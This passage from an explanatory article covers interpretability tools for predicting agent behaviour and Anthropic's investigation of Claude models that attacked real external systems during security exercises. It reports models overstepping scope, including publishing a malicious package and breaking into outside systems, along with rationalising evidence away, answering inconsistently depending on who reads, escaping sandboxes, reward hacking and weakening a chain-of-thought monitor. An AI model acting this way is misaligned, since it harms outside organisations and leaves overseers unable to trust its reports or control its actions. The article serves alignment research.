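| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and with more tool calls or more tokens per call. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools but found none.

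### Why reading the activations didn't help

The predictors did use the tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main reason is that the tools describe things without connecting them. The output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). When the researchers checked the descriptions for every token, instead of only the tokens Opus had chosen, the figure was still 1.2%. Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could already infer from the transcript.

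A mistake by Gemma shows how a description can mislead. A user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default value for an unrelated tool. Changing that default therefore affected which channel Gemma looked up, but Opus had concluded that it wouldn't, because the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers and xqc is one.

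The same kinds of tool have helped investigators find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them. The activations of those models often contain concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, so investigators can look for those concepts. When a model behaves oddly without that training, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, which doesn't stand out in the activations.

Supporters of these tools often say they are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases where natural-language autoencoders had suggested a cause, including the rigged tool, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the rigged tool, it was the first guess in all 20 attempts.

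The researchers acknowledge several of the study's limits. The tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could also change them would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. The result therefore doesn't apply to patching or steering. Nobody knows the best score a predictor could reach, since some effects may be impossible to foresee. The researchers also selected behaviours that were fairly frequent and had causes that a clean edit could reveal. In their blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations.

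Researchers turn to activation readings when no edit can settle the question, as Anthropic did in its investigation of agents that entered real systems. They often want to know what a model believed, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about belief usually imply a counterfactual. For example, a reading that the model thought it had permission is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without that belief. They consider the tools valuable but recommend treating causal claims based on readings as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

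Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly argues that decision-makers are unlikely to take action with significant downsides because of a reading of the model's internal activity alone, even a well-supported one. A reading would be more useful if it led investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly wrong.

### Comparing the methods

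Variance partitioning, input edits and activation interventions answer different questions about the same agent.

| | Variance partitioning | Input edits | Activation interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher varies | Prompt, model and random draw | One or more parts of the text | Activations at chosen layers and tokens |
| Population | The prompts and models in the study | Repeated runs from one context, or from a stated set of contexts | The contexts used to find and test the intervention |
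| Number returned | Each source's share of the variance | Change in the action rate | Share of a behavioural difference restored, or change in the action rate |
| What it can't see | Tendencies that never vary, and how any source produces its effect | Causes nobody edited, and tendencies that the new text only overrides | Components that act alike in both contexts, and what activated the component |

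The numbers aren't interchangeable. In the log-file case, instructions might account for 33% of the variance, rewording might lower the deletion rate by 29 percentage points, and a patch might restore 60% of the difference in scores. All three could be correct. The first would change with a different mix of instructions, the second with a different replacement text, and the third with a different layer.

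An internal cause and an external one can also be part of the same causal chain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. An auditor who only removed the system prompt would attribute the even numbers to the input.

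The researchers then kept the text the same and changed the activations. They took the autoencoder's description of the token that closes the reward code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model along the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two descriptions. Odd numbers became much more common. The system prompt had activated the representation that the researchers changed, so the two experiments interrupted the same process at different points. An auditor who made only this second intervention might miss the prompt's role and report an internal drive to seek reward.

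To find out whether the process reflects a broader disposition, the auditor has to test the model on other prompts. If the same representation becomes active in many tasks whenever a score is at stake, and suppressing it changes the model's behaviour in those tasks too, then the model has a general tendency to respond to rewards. If the representation affects behaviour only after this line of code, the tendency is much narrower.

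## Anthropic's investigation of agents that entered real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates why some Claude models attacked outside organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The researchers replayed and edited the transcripts, questioned the models partway through, gave the same transcripts to other models, examined activations and searched the training data for a cause.

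### From operational failure to misalignment

In each exercise, the agent had to break into a fictional company's system and find a piece of secret information, called the flag. The prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope. It said that the agent had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, the agent could reach the open internet.

| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
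|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | A simulation |
| Internal research model | Lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated system, but stopped when it recognised a real company | A replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
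| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Lost contact with its target and broke into an outside system | Part of the exercise |

The first search covered more than 141,000 runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs. Six in 141,000 isn't a useful action rate, because most of those runs may never have put the agent in a comparable position. A separate test, in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, gives a better idea of the rate. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

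On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's argument that the models did what the evaluation asked, mostly while holding a false belief about their environment. By September, Anthropic had revised this view, conceding that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. It now saw two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that help justify its actions. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

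Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the incidents described in the July account count as mistakes, because the models didn't realise they were harming anyone. The September account is harder to classify, since a model may sincerely believe something false, but only because the belief lets it continue the task.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was acting on real systems, the researchers showed each tool output from its run, without the preceding context, to separate instances of the same model. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly identified new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether they were real in 27%.

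The comparison isn't quite even. The separate instances were answering a direct question, while the agent was busy with a task. They also hadn't read the prompt, which gave the agent a good reason to start out believing in a simulation. But this initial belief should have weakened as evidence built up. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is twice as likely to come from the real internet. If the outputs are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

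odds that the internet is real after n outputs = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

After ten outputs, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the internet is real. An agent can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the simulation is a perfect replica, because then every output is equally likely whether the internet is real or simulated, and no evidence counts against the simulation. The internal research model reached nearly this view.

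The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the package. The harness twice replaced the agent's history with a summary. The rate fell to near zero after the first summary but jumped to about 40% after the second. The outside world was the same before and after each summary, so the model's answers depended heavily on how its history was written.

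The answers also depended on who would read them. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but did so in 27% when the question described the reply as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. That is true if the model had a settled belief. But Shkolnikov's experiment with secret numbers showed that a model can produce an answer without choosing one beforehand, and some of these contradictions may arise in the same way.

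Biased reasoning can also mislead anyone who relies on the chain of thought. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

### Cues that changed words but not actions

If Mythos 5 acted because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that the system was real should have made it less likely to act. The researchers tested this at two points, before any harmful action and just as the model was about to commit to its plan. They edited the preceding tool output to include signs of either a real or a simulated system, then resampled five turns. The table gives approximate results for the later point.

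| Evidence in the tool output | Model says the target may be real | Model acts outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11% | 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |

The model's stated doubts therefore had no clear effect on its actions. In one replay, it wrote that the system looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and continued anyway.

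The researchers then added a line stating that the host was on the public internet. In these replays, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Together, these edits suggest that it mattered to the model whether its target was real. An agent that goes ahead unless it is almost certain of causing real harm would behave the same way. Raising its estimate of the chance of a real target from 5% to 40% would make it express more doubt without stopping it, while an unambiguous statement would stop it. This explanation fits Anthropic's definition of recklessness and doesn't require the model to have secretly known that the target was real. But the added line may have worked partly because the model read it as a warning to stop. An auditor could test this by stating just as plainly that the host is real, while adding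 that its owner has agreed to the exercise.

### Momentum

The agent's own earlier actions also affected whether it stopped. The researchers inserted a user message near the harmful actions to remind the agent that only systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the agent's turns came between this reminder and the next action.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
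|---|---|
| Last in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. The percentages are consistent with as few as 20 replays per condition. With so few, the differences between 55%, 45% and 40% could be due to chance, but the drop from 90% is too large for that. Context length is also unlikely to explain the drop, since one extra turn adds little to a long transcript.

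The intervening turns presumably came from the original run, which contained no reminder. If so, the edited transcript shows the model receiving an instruction and then ignoring it. This would rarely happen in a real run, because the model usually stopped when the reminder was the last thing it had read. The 40% stopping rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a reminder would work in practice, but it is good evidence that the model's own out-of-scope actions can make a reminder less effective. Researchers could check this by replacing the intervening turns with the same number of turns of permitted work. If the model still stopped 90% of the time, the drop to 40% would be due to the content of the original turns rather than their number.

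UK AISI found that Mythos 5 was even harder to stop. The researchers resumed the attack in a simulated environment from an edited summary of the agent's history, and observed the model for up to 50 turns. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, once the summary included about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet even with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it continued in three of 25.

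This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the model from taking the original route. But Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while UK AISI put its clarifications in a summary whose plans still included further steps of the attack. UK AISI also gave the model more turns to resume the attack. Both results are compatible with a momentum effect, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it.

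The UK AISI researchers also asked Mythos 5 about its target after every turn. As the attack continued, the model more often said that the person it was targeting was simulated. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the new tool outputs and judged that in 18 of the 25 runs they were evidence against any connection between the target and the exercise. New evidence therefore doesn't explain Mythos 5's growing confidence. The justifications that the researchers classed as clearly invalid all favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas random errors would have favoured both conclusions.

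### A model that stopped once

The internal research model was more careful. After its target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It found genuine security certificates, which suggested that it was, but also replies that seemed to arrive too quickly. It judged 31% of the evidence to be real, while a separate instance that saw each item in isolation judged 66% to be real. The research model later recognised the name of a real company and ended its attack.

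The researchers resampled up to ten actions from the same point in the transcript and counted how often the model backed off. These replays show that the model does not reliably stop when it discovers a real target, though an auditor reading only the transcript might conclude that it does.

| Change | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Fictitious company name or other clearly fake details | 0% |
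| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the environment is real | 100% |

The original decision to stop was therefore unusual. The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But if the same reasons kept it going each time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

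The control with the neutral statement shows that inserting text into the reasoning can itself have an effect, so the fair comparison for the 100% is 14%. The result shows that an explicit conclusion in the model's reasoning is enough to stop it. It doesn't show that the model would reach this conclusion by itself, and in most replays the model apparently didn't.

In another edit, the researchers told the model that it could use a command to end the task, without penalty, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. The model then gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. When the replay started later, as the model was questioning whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of cases. This shows that much of the model's persistence depended on instructions that offered no acceptable way to fail. The experiment doesn't separate the effects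 of the command, the permission to use it and the promise of no penalty.

### A model that thought it had permission

When questioned at various points in the attack, Opus 4.7 correctly answered that the company was real 89% of the time, and answered that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. Its reasons were that the system was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. The researchers therefore edited the signs that the company was real separately from the signs that access was forbidden.

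| Added to the context | Replays with any action against the company | Replays with changes, scans or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| Message from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real shouldn't change the behaviour of a model that already believes it, but evidence about permission should, and in this experiment it did. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. With so few replays, the registration record could have lowered the rate by up to about 20 points without a detectable effect, and the observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

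Opus 4.7 seems to have acted on a belief about permission that it never checked. In replays of key moments, it questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. But when the researchers asked who had authorised it to access a real company's system, it always conceded that nobody had. The question may have suggested that answer, as a direct question about reality may have done with the separate instances of Mythos 5.

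### Weak signs in the activations

These edits cannot show whether Mythos 5 had unstated doubts about being in a simulation. The researchers looked for such doubts with natural-language autoencoders and with a second tool that measures how much an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

The model's reasoning mentioned a simulation for 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description suggested that something was real, although the surrounding text didn't. The second tool found slightly raised activity for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

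The word "real" in these descriptions is ambiguous. One description referred to a real checkout page that had just loaded, which could mean that the page was outside the simulation or only that it worked. The descriptions also suggested rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied causing harm. But Anthropic points out that an answer arguing for a simulation is already giving a justification, so the description may reflect only the text. The researchers regard these readings as weak evidence and inconclusive on their own. No experiment changed the activations behind them to see whether the attack would stop.

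### Other models, given the same transcripts

The researchers gave other models the transcripts up to just before a harmful action, to see how much the behaviour depended on the model. The table shows roughly how often each model declined to proceed on the next turn.

| Source of the transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
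| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 always declined in one incident and almost never in another, which is a strong interaction between model and context. An auditor who had tested Opus 5 only on the Mythos 5 transcript would have been badly misled.

The original models may also look worse, regardless of their general character, because they are continuing their own text while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are reading another model's. Models can resist text that departs from their own preferences. Anthropic therefore cautions against treating these single-turn results as estimates of how a newer model would behave from the start.

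### Simulated replications

The researchers built simulated versions of the incidents in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. UK AISI ran a similar test on 100 scenarios, but counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | At least one severely harmful action | Tried to deliver malicious code |
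|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst of the three models in both tests, but the tests show different amounts of improvement in the newer models. One reason is that Anthropic's measure also counts less advanced steps, such as creating a fake identity. Anthropic's automated auditor also tried to bring out bad behaviour.

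The cause of the improvement is also unclear. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models considered this far more often. The newer models may behave better, or they may be better at recognising tests of their behaviour.

Suspecting a simulation has the opposite effect. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's test, the model reasoned that the environment was not real, or at least that the people in it were not. These models were right, whereas Mythos 5 was wrong to think so in the incident. The replications therefore can't show how often a model would act the same way towards a target it had good reason to think was real.

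### Looking for a cause in training

A comparison between models shows that their weights affect behaviour, but not how the difference arose. The researchers searched the training data for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The share of such episodes fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in training. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest action on the grounds that the environment was simulated, and these episodes also became rarer.

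Anthropic takes this as evidence that training didn't directly reward biased reasoning, although it found no definite root cause. The evidence is limited because the episodes were much milder than the incident. A habit learned from harmless shortcuts could lead to something worse in a new setting, even if the shortcuts didn't become more frequent during training.

Experiments that change the training are more informative. The researchers continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, adding more alignment environments. These include impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the final model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the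 model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

But biased reasoning can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Most of the older models scored between about 4.5 and 5.9 on the same test, worse than Mythos 5's score, yet they took severely harmful actions much less often in the simulated exercise. Mythos 5 must differ from them in some other way, such as being more persistent or more skilled at carrying out an attack.

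Another experiment suggests that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its work, may be a cause. The researchers simulated an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of Anthropic's production models reproduced the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can create the disposition, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

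### Environment, self-generated context and model

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The environments also gave the agents reasons to continue. After accidentally making its target unreachable, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working, and it tried seven more times. If the command had worked, the attack would probably not have happened. The environment is the best-supported explanation for this incident, though the researchers haven't examined it in the same depth, and the model could still have stopped acting without the command.

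The environment alone can't explain what Mythos 5 did, because Opus 5 always declined to continue when given the same transcript. Models also differed outside security exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that no agent could complete within its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in none, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. Anthropic's text nevertheless describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try. These results support the view that Mythos 5 is disposed to cross boundaries when a task has no permitted solution, but they are weak evidence about its behaviour in ordinary work.

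Self-generated context helped turn that disposition into a long attack. The internal research model's attack did not start mainly because of a single unlucky sample. When the researchers replayed the model's deliberation, in 75% of runs it concluded that the internet was simulated. Chance played a larger part in how the attack ended than in how it started.

The edits support fairly specific claims about what would have stopped each model: for Mythos 5, an unambiguous statement that the target was real; for the internal research model, an explicit conclusion in its own reasoning that the target was real; and for Opus 4.7, a clear denial of permission. They don't establish what Mythos 5 believed. Replays that start in the middle of an attack also include the harmful actions already in the transcript, and language models simulated many of the later tool outputs and graded the results. Anthropic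 says it trusts the chain of thought and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is surprising, because relying on the models' own statements led to the July account that Anthropic had to revise.

Anthropic was investigating models it had trained itself. It has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. UK AISI is also giving METR access to its own transcripts.
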